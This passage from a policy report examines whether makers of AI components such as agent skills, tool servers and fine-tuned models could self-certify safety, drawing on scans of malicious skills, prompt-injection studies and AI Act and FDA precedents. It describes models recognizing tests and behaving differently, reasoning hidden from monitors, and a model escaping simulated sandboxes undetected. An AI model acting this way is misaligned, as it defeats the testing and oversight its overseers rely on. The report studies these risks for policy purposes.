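An agent skill is a file of written instructions, sometimes with small programs attached, that an AI agent can load for a particular task. Researchers have studied skills more than the other components because attackers began publishing malicious ones within months of the format's introduction in October 2025.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. A scan of the files flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and recorded what it did. Two of them reviewed the 762 skills that had triggered a warning and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of those collected.

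This method produced very few false alarms, but it missed some attacks. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed flagged skills and found that 1.9 percent were malicious. At that rate, the flagged skills would include about 80 more malicious ones, raising the malicious share to roughly 0.24 percent. The true share could be higher still, because many flagged skills contained code that never ran during the 60-second test, and nobody ran the skills that passed the first scan.

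Faults are far more common than malice. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned 31,132 skills from December 2025 and reported high-severity findings in 5.2 percent of them. Defenders of self-certification can fairly point out that almost all skill makers appear to be honest, but the exemption would depend more on whether those makers notice their own mistakes.

Scanning alone would greatly overstate the number of malicious skills, because most alarms are false. In a test described in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), one popular scanner flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills and 33 of 60 harmless ones. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 16 are malicious, the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The scanner would flag about 15 of the malicious skills and nearly 5,500 harmless ones, so only about one flagged skill in 380 would be malicious. A regulator that relied on such a scanner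 to choose components for review would still have to review more than half of the marketplace.

Checking a skill against the rest of its project removes many false alarms. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, assembled 238,180 skills. They took 2,887 cases in which a scanner had flagged a skill from a public code repository and compared each skill with the rest of its project. A skill that reads a password, for instance, looks less alarming if it belongs to a password manager. Only 15 of the flagged cases, or 0.52 percent, remained suspicious. However, a patient attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

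### What marketplaces and AI companies check

The two registries that Liu and colleagues studied gathered skills automatically from public code repositories without vetting them. Other marketplaces added automatic scans after researchers reported malicious skills. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, uses an AI-based detector and VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. Skills.sh uses several outside scanners, and SkillsDirectory applies more than 50 rules. ClawHub's scans marked 46.8 percent of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23 percent at Skills.sh and 6 percent at SkillsDirectory. The marketplaces show these results to users as guidance, and flagged skills can stay on the site.

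*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, had 65,175 listings by June 2026. Its three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all examined, or 38 percent. For the same study, experts judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Individual scanners had flagged between 22 and 61 percent of the skills that the experts thought needed human review. These rates may not hold for the whole marketplace, because they come from a small pool of older skills that had not changed since March. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) notes that a detector may also identify the malicious part of a skill and still not block it.

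Hugging Face scans model files for malicious code, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the site had labeled malicious test files "Safe" when none of its scanners supported their format. Kraishan writes that the official MCP registry largely lacks the signatures, proof of origin and automatic malware review that older software registries have developed. Li and Gao found 516 listings in other MCP registries that a stranger could have taken over, because the owner had deleted or renamed the account behind them.

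The companies that make AI applications leave much of the checking to the user. Li and Gao examined four applications in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop. By default, each required the user to approve every use of a tool, though users could turn on an automatic mode. The applications generally accepted whatever description a server supplied without checking it. A user who sees a request to "read calendar" can refuse it but has no practical way to judge whether the server behind it is safe.

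Some makers voluntarily do better. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of skills for researchers, publishes its scan results, including 11 skills with at least one critical finding. It explains why its makers consider many of the findings false alarms, acknowledges a real one that they fixed, and gives outsiders a way to dispute its conclusions. Of the practices described here, this is the closest to what the exemption would require of a maker, and it is evidence that self-certification can be honest and open. The makers still judge their own work, but a skeptical expert can check their reasoning.

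### Malicious skills on ClawHub and elsewhere

In early 2026, attackers placed more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 20 percent of everything on the site at the time, according to a report by the technology company Cisco cited in *SKILLLITE* (2026). *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86 percent used the same basic trick. It concluded that the skills came mostly from a few large campaigns, so the 20 percent figure does not mean that one maker in five was dishonest.

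Outside researchers found many of the malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 cases, confirmed by hand, from a scan of ClawHub's past and current listings. Some were still active when the report came out, and attackers had republished others under new names. After ClawHub removed a listing, the same attacker could replace it within minutes.

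The 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed were on two other registries. One attacker had published 54 percent of them. None could have been available for much more than three months when the researchers collected them, because the format was new. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them, but this did not delete copies people had already installed.

### Behavior and use

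Almost all these studies looked for security faults, which leave traces in code or written instructions, while misaligned behavior usually doesn't. A scan of the shoe shop's model could show that its files contain no known malware, but not whether the model still refuses dangerous requests or lies to customers about refunds. Finding that out requires running the model and judging its answers, as Han and Takahashi did for about twenty of the millions of models on Hugging Face. A scan of the calendar plugin is more informative because much of the risk lies in its code and permissions, but it can't show what an assistant will do with the appointments it reads.

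The counts also give a component that nobody uses the same weight as one with a million users. Xiong and Zhang found that 78 percent of listings on ClawHub have neither a star nor a comment, and that the top tenth account for 47 percent of downloads. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of the MCP projects it examined as abandoned or of little value. The 7.6 percent of servers with serious faults could put hardly anyone at risk if most are abandoned projects, or a large share of users if a few are very popular. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's popularity and its number of faults, so both remain possible.

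Downloads are a rough measure of use. The shoe-shop firm might download a base model once, fine-tune it and serve 100,000 customers without publishing it, and none of these studies would count the fine-tuned model. The companies that run AI assistants could measure tool use much better, because each request to a tool passes through their software.

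## Whether experts agree on what makes an AI component safe

An AI component would qualify for the exemption only if experts broadly agreed, based on public evidence, that its stated use was safe. For ordinary software, engineers have something close to the shared training and standard tests of toxicology. They have much less of this for the behavior of AI models, because researchers still disagree about how much to trust a test that finds no problems.

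### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of the field, but it dates from late 2023, before almost every model now on sale was released. It covers 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. Only 20 percent thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

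A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), questioned 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The FDA gives no weight to the opinion of scientists who lack the relevant expertise. By that standard, many AI experts would not count as experts on AI safety.

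Experts who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI could still agree about a particular component. Two researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and 50 percent could both think that a calendar plugin that only displays appointments doesn't change it. None of these surveys asked about components, so how far experts agree about them has to be inferred from other evidence.

Experts agree on many of the precautions that developers should take. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Ninety-eight percent agreed that leading developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and have outsiders audit their models. Schuett's team did not ask what results from these checks would be good enough.

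Food law sets a default safety margin of 100 to 1. The nearest AI counterpart may be a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, which reserves its top grade for chatbots that give harmful answers to fewer than 0.1 percent of its prompts. But experts have not agreed that earning this grade on one test makes a chatbot safe. If the shoe-shop firm reported that its model answered 4 of 1,000 dangerous requests, two competent reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it had passed.

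### Tests that models recognize

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing the field has to an official statement of consensus. More than 100 experts contribute to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 2026 edition, published in February, concluded that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. So experts broadly agree that the tests are inadequate.

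In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a study of how AI systems might become harder to oversee. The study, introduced in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, was based on 25 expert interviews. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A safety conclusion based on the experts' view in May might have needed revision seven months later.

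Developers describe the same difficulty. On September 3, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on testing that model. Six days later it added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In November, OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to passages of the new system card quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

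An AI model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Toxicologists don't have this problem, because a rat's liver reacts to a chemical the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Suppose a developer tests a model 300 times for deception and finds none. If the tests resemble real use, the true rate of deception is probably below 1 percent. But if the model recognizes 80 percent of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does, only 60 of the tests are informative and the true rate could be as high as 5 percent. If it recognizes all 300, the developer has learned nothing about its behavior in real use.

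The developer usually cannot tell which of these cases applies. A model may write in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but it may also recognize one without writing so. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's December findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The tests measured mathematics rather than deception, but they suggest that developers can rely less on written reasoning to reveal what a model has worked out.

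A capable model could easily tell a standard list of dangerous requests from a shoe shop's correspondence. Recognizing a test doesn't mean that the model will misbehave outside it, and many small firms fine-tune models well behind the frontier, which are probably worse at spotting tests. Embedding safety questions in realistic customer conversations would make the test harder to recognize, and the firm needs to do this anyway to find misalignment that appears only in familiar settings.

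### One conclusion, different reasons

Experts can agree that a system is low-risk without agreeing on why. For example, in October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment.

Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behavior, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from the misalignment it knew about. It acknowledged, among other limitations, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

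In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

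Experts who agree for different reasons may disagree when circumstances change. Suppose two toxicologists agree that an ingredient is safe in cereal bars, one because she considers it harmless at any dose and the other because the bars contain so little. They will disagree as soon as a company triples the amount. METR's agreement with Anthropic is similarly limited. An argument from weak capabilities doesn't hold for a stronger model, and it may stop holding for the old model if someone connects it to a tool that lets it do more. A component maker who cited both organizations as agreeing that the base model was safe would overstate their agreement.

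METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, and pointed to minor misbehavior that those tests had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding whether to allow its release could not have had that evidence, so defenders of early release have a fair point when they argue that some of the most persuasive evidence of safety comes from use.

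In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It again agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a survey of how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The company would have had little reason to look for this mistake, because it favored the company's conclusion.

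METR and Anthropic may even disagree about whether a model has reached an agreed warning sign. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The exemption requires experts to agree on what the public evidence shows, and METR and Anthropic differed on that. Someone defending self-certification could reply that METR reached Anthropic's conclusion every time, so a regulator would have gained little by waiting for it. That may be true of these models. The reviews also concern catastrophe, which is much harder to rule out than a leaked appointment.

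### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR could make these judgments only because Anthropic let it see nonpublic material. Examples withheld from the public version of the August report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An expert who read only the published report would therefore have been too confident in that monitoring.

A later review depended even more on confidential evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. It added that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so other experts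 might have read it differently had they been allowed to see it.

Anthropic has a serious reason not to publish the details, since doing so might speed up a technology that many people already consider dangerous. But general recognition cannot depend on confidential information, so the model would not qualify even if Anthropic's conclusion were correct and METR were right to accept it.

Tool makers are in a better position. About two thirds of the servers in the official registry that Kraishan studied had source code available, so any security engineer could inspect them. The shoe-shop firm is in between. It can publish its test questions and results but not its training data, and if it fine-tuned a closed base model, it knows no more than any other outsider about how the developer trained that model.

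### Who would count as qualified

The people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that make them. In a survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, published by the Pew Research Center in 2025, 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Employment may have influenced their opinions, or people who trust companies may be more willing to work for them. Either way, a maker that chose its experts from industry could expect a more favorable panel.

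Independent organizations have ties to developers too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's access at any time. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR reported that it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's prepublication review.

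People also move between the two organizations. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his decision to join METR by arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. A reviewer with his background knows where to look for weaknesses but may have to judge former colleagues' work, though Benton's essay shows little sign of excessive loyalty.

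Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would remove many of the people best able to find faults. Some of the most damaging evidence against AI defenses has come from developers' own employees. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and similar tricks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

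The designers may have been honest, but they had tested their defenses against fixed or weak attacks, while Nasr and colleagues adapted each attack to the defense it targeted. The maker of an AI component could easily make the same mistake in good faith. As with food panels, it matters who chooses the experts, but for AI it matters almost as much whether those experts are trying to make the component fail.

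These problems are less severe for small components. Thousands of security engineers who have never worked for a frontier developer could assess a calendar plugin without special access. Far fewer people can judge whether fine-tuning has changed a model's behavior in ways that standard tests miss.

### Properties that experts can agree on

A maker can avoid most of this doubt by making a narrower claim, such as that a plugin cannot send or delete anything. Engineers have agreed for decades that a program should have only the permissions it needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out that principle in 1975, and it is now a standard part of training in computer security. An expert can confirm the maker's claim by reading the plugin's code and the permissions it requests, and a second expert should get the same answer.

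Memory safety is another such property. A memory-safe program cannot read or overwrite memory that it has no right to use. Attackers have long exploited faults that allow this. Experts agree on the definition, on programming languages that prevent most such faults, and on the benefit. Google reported in 2024 that these faults had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent as its engineers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages.

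Claims like these come close to meeting the food standard. Many people are qualified to judge them using shared methods, and the evidence can be public. But a component can have a property that experts have verified and still be unsafe. A memory-safe plugin with permission to send e-mail could still forward a user's appointments to a stranger. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, agents leaked passwords through tools that all worked as their makers had promised. A narrow property is enough for the exemption only when it rules out every serious harm the stated use could cause.

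Experts nearly agree on what makes a display-only calendar plugin safe. If the plugin can only read appointments, and nothing connected to the assistant can send information out, the remaining harms are mostly wrong or misleading answers about the user's schedule. Experts who disagree about almost everything else in AI safety could accept this because it doesn't depend on the model's intentions or on whether the model recognizes when it is being tested.

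Experts would also largely agree about the version that can send invitations, but their agreement would be a reason not to exempt it. Given the results that Nasr and colleagues reported, few security researchers would be reasonably certain that an assistant could read strangers' messages without ever obeying instructions in them. The developer could reduce the risk by requiring the user to approve every invitation, but a check of the code cannot show whether tired users read what they approve.

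The code-running tool would need a sandbox, and recent evidence makes its quality more important. In the AISI tests, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, according to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of the trials, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all trials. This was a prerelease version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

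A maker should therefore not treat a monitor as a substitute for a barrier that blocks the escape. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Security engineers have much more experience testing barriers than monitors. They could plausibly agree that a tool for analyzing spreadsheets is safe inside a strong sandbox that the user can't switch off, although a more capable base model might find a way out that they missed.

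Experts are least likely to agree that the shoe shop's model is safe, even though it looks more harmless than a tool that runs code. Restricting its permissions would not help, and results from fine-tuning experiments vary too much for experts to predict what this dataset would do to this base model. It would therefore not qualify for an exemption at present. AISI writes more generally in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended".

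The firm could answer that weakened refusals hardly matter when anyone can download an uncensored model. If the firm's base model is no more capable than the uncensored ones, a criminal gains little by using the shoe shop's model. This argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the model adds little to an existing danger. The FDA relied on a similar comparison when it affirmed partly hydrogenated fish oil as safe, and the oils it used for comparison turned out to be harmful. The argument also fails if the firm fine-tunes a model more capable than the uncensored ones, or if the model deceives the shop's customers.

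Experts could still come to agree that a restricted training method is safe, much as they do about memory-safe languages, if repeated studies found that the method preserved a model's refusals and honesty across many datasets and base models.

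## Self-classification in AI, medical device and aviation rules

Several existing rules let a maker decide, at least in part, how closely others check its product. The European Union's AI Act lets a company conclude that a system on the Act's high-risk list is not high-risk. In the United States, medical device makers can win clearance by showing that a product resembles one already on sale, and the aviation regulator appoints Boeing employees to approve parts of Boeing's aircraft. The device and aircraft rules have been in use long enough to have a record of results, but the European rule has not yet taken effect.

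| Rule | Who judges? | What does the regulator see before sale? | Must the maker wait for an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAS self-affirmation | The company | Nothing, unless the company files a notice | No |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The company | A short registration, and the full assessment if it asks | No |
| US device clearance | The FDA | A comparison with an earlier device, with test data | Yes |
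| Pre-agreed changes to an AI device | The FDA for the plan, the company for each change | The plan | Only for the plan |
| Delegated aircraft certification | The regulator and company employees acting for it | Whatever it has not delegated, plus what the company reports | Yes |

### Article 6(3) of the AI Act

The AI Act lists uses of AI that it presumes to be high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The "provider", meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must then manage the risks, keep technical documentation and test the system's accuracy. Under Article 6(3), it can avoid these duties if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the wording. In plainer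 terms, the system must do one of the following:

1. perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting job applications by position;
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh marks, without replacing or influencing the original judgment unless a person properly reviews it;
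4. prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents that an official will then evaluate.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well an applicant would do a job. A program that sorts applications by the job applied for could therefore qualify for the exception, but one that ranks applicants could not.

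The provider must document its assessment before it markets the system and give that documentation to national authorities on request. The test is easier to meet than the GRAS standard in one respect, because the provider needs neither published evidence nor any expert's agreement.

A wrong conclusion also matters less than it would under the component exemption. For most uses on the list, a provider that accepts the high-risk label still checks its own compliance, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Article 6(3) therefore mostly exempts a company from compliance work rather than from outside review.

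Self-assessment can still be valuable. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt an emotion recognition program from an art installation and assessed it with a questionnaire from the German research organization Fraunhofer. The data for the original version included too little information about race and age to test its fairness. Technical tests revealed further weaknesses, including inconsistent performance, which the researchers corrected. They examined only two of the questionnaire's six areas and concluded that the questionnaire could not replace the unfinished European standards. But they found real faults in their own system because they had to test it, and a provider that relies on Article 6(3) has no such duty.

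### Registration after the 2026 amendments

Providers that use Article 6(3) must still register their systems in an EU database. Summaries differ on this because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to abolish the requirement. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept it and described registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected to the proposal.

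The amendment shortened the entry. A provider must still identify itself and the system, describe the system's purpose, state which of the four conditions it relies on, and say whether the system is on the market. It no longer has to summarize its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. A job applicant could therefore learn that a company considers its recruitment software a narrow procedural tool, but not why.

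Even this short entry would give European authorities a list of companies' private conclusions to sample from, which the FDA lacks. The Act also lets authorities reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules. The list will have gaps, however, because a provider has to register only if it accepts that its system falls under one of the Act's listed uses, so a company that wrongly believes otherwise will leave no entry.

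Nobody yet knows how well these rules work, because Article 6(3) has no enforcement record. The high-risk duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many systems will not be covered at first. A company that has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years if its maker can describe every update as minor.

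### Components and whole systems

The Commission was supposed to explain Article 6 by February 2026, but published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the draft treats the Article 6(3) exception as narrow. It also addresses components that are safe separately but unsafe together. If several elements form an AI agent, the provider must judge the combined system, and cannot use the exception just because each element would qualify alone. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reads the draft the same way.

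Using the calendar plugin to arrange interviews with applicants whom a person has already chosen is probably a narrow procedural task. If an agent ranks the applicants and then uses the same plugin to invite the best ten, the agent as a whole is high-risk. Under the component exemption, the plugin's developer could classify the plugin separately from the agent, although the difference would be smaller if the plugin's stated use described the rest of the system.

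Most AI components will never need Article 6(3) because their uses, such as answering questions about shoe orders or running code to analyze a spreadsheet, are not on the list. The Act requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give that system's provider the information it needs, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. But the rule does not cover most tools that developers publish under free and open-source licenses, which include many of the plugins and skills that researchers have scanned.

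### One third of the original computing power

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model may also become the provider of a new model. Such a provider must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. If the model is among the most capable, the provider must also assess and reduce its wider risks to society.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when this happens. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that it depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the threshold applies only to companies other than the original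 provider, because further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its *General FAQ* still gave the same threshold in April 2026. The FAQ says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, and that a company whose fine-tuning exceeds it has to document only its own changes.

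The shoe-shop firm would be far below the threshold. If its 20,000 conversations average 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and it trains on them three times, it trains on 30 million tokens in total. If the base model's developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the firm has used about two millionths of the original computing power. It would need roughly 170,000 times as much data to reach the one-third threshold.

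Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples takes little computing power, but it made one Llama model comply with most harmful requests. A company could also use a great deal of computing power to teach a model Finnish without changing which requests it refuses.

In the Commission's defense, anyone can calculate the threshold before training begins, and it is meant to decide who must document a model, not which models are safe. A company that does not know how much computing power went into the original model can use one third of 10²³ operations as the threshold, or one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The Act can also cover risky fine-tuning through its rules on high-risk systems. Paul, Weiss notes that a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for a listed use, such as recruitment, may become the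 provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. But neither rule would cover a model that has lost its refusals and is used to answer questions about shoes.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate avoidance

Self-classification can fail even if companies are honest. In 2023, the German organization appliedAI tried to classify 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18 percent high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and could not clearly place the other 40 percent. The final Act is clearer on some points, but people still find some of its terms difficult.

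In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff classified AI systems with an online questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of them. Some found it hard to tell whether their product was an "AI system" or a "safety component", and several misread questions about prohibited practices because they considered possible misuse instead of intended use. Half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the questionnaire without help. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions.

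The study measured confidence and difficulty, so it does not show how many employees chose the wrong category. An earlier study that Schnitzer and colleagues cite found some evidence that people without legal training could classify systems with a decision tree, but it used a draft of the law. Better explanations and examples would probably help. A small firm making a plugin would have more trouble than these employees, who had a tool built for the task and an expert they could contact.

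Companies also have a financial reason to choose the lower category. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. It also describes ways to obey the Act's wording while defeating its purpose. A provider might define its product's intended use very narrowly and leave its customers responsible for any other use. A customer might steer a model with written prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had not modified the system. Other companies might add a person who approves whatever the AI recommends.

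These are mostly predictions, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoidance of such a new law. They rely partly on precedents from other fields. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, for example, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to develop crops that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. Under the draft guidelines, a company could not avoid high-risk classification just by including a general clause in its terms of service that forbids high-risk uses, if its marketing or examples make such a use reasonably foreseeable.

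A provider can also choose a favorable way to calculate risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but does not specify the event whose probability the provider should measure. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) calls the exploitation of such gaps "risk hacking". If a system seriously harms someone once in every 100,000 conversations, the risk per conversation looks tiny, but at a million conversations a year the system will seriously harm about ten people annually. A provider could also collect very little data, observe no harm and estimate the probability as zero. The paper suggests requiring estimates under several definitions of probability, which would at least make a selective choice easier to notice.

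### Medical devices that resemble earlier ones

American medical device law has a better-tested way to spare familiar products a full review. The FDA exempts many simple devices, such as bandages, from review before sale. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer can use a procedure called 510(k), which requires it to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. High-risk devices normally need full approval, which usually requires clinical trials. A third procedure covers low- and moderate-risk devices that have no earlier device to match.

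The manufacturer chooses the earlier device for comparison and supplies the tests, but it cannot sell the new device until the FDA finds the two equivalent. The FDA therefore knows the new device exists, whereas it may not know about a self-affirmed food ingredient. The scientific standard is less demanding than the one for food ingredients in one respect, though, because equivalence does not establish that the earlier device was safe.

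Small differences can add up when each device relies on the one before it. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, recalled a metal hip implant in 2010 after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. Around one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial, and in a 2013 article Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced that clearance back through 95 earlier devices. A developer who fine-tuned an already fine-tuned model, and claimed at each step that little had changed, could let differences add up in the same way, but much faster.

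The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded in 2011 that 510(k) was not designed to determine whether devices are safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. The same year, Diana Zuckerman and colleagues reported that 71 percent of the devices in the most serious recalls from 2005 through 2009 had gone through 510(k), compared with 19 percent that had full approval. These figures show that many devices cleared as similar to earlier ones could kill or seriously injure patients when they failed. They do not prove that cleared devices are more dangerous, because clearances outnumber full approvals by dozens to one.

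AI devices have used the same procedures. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorized more than 1,250 of them by early 2025, about three quarters in radiology. None used generative AI. In a 2025 study of 950 such devices, Branden Lee and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them at least once and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Many recalls require only a software correction, but the study still gives the FDA a measured failure rate, which it has never had for self-affirmed ingredients.

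### Changes to a device already on sale

Device law comes closest to self-affirmation when a manufacturer changes a device that the FDA has already cleared. The manufacturer decides whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it decides the change could not, it records its reasons in its own files and sells the changed device. FDA inspectors can read the files later.

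The Japanese company Olympus relied on this judgment when it redesigned its duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass down the throat to treat the bile ducts. It began selling the new model in the United States in 2010 without seeking clearance, and the FDA told it in 2014 that it should have sought it. By then, hospitals in several countries had linked duodenoscopes to outbreaks of drug-resistant infections. Senate investigators later counted at least 250 patients infected through scopes of this type, including other companies' models. A review in 2010 might not have prevented the infections, because few people then understood how hard the scopes were to clean, but it would have given someone outside Olympus a chance to question the design.

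For AI devices, Congress created an alternative in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

Suppose a program finds 94 percent of the tumors in a set of chest scans, and the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners if it still finds at least 92 percent. Under the plan, the manufacturer can immediately release a retrained version that finds 95 percent, but not one that finds only 90 percent. The manufacturer still does the testing, but it can't lower the pass mark after seeing the result.

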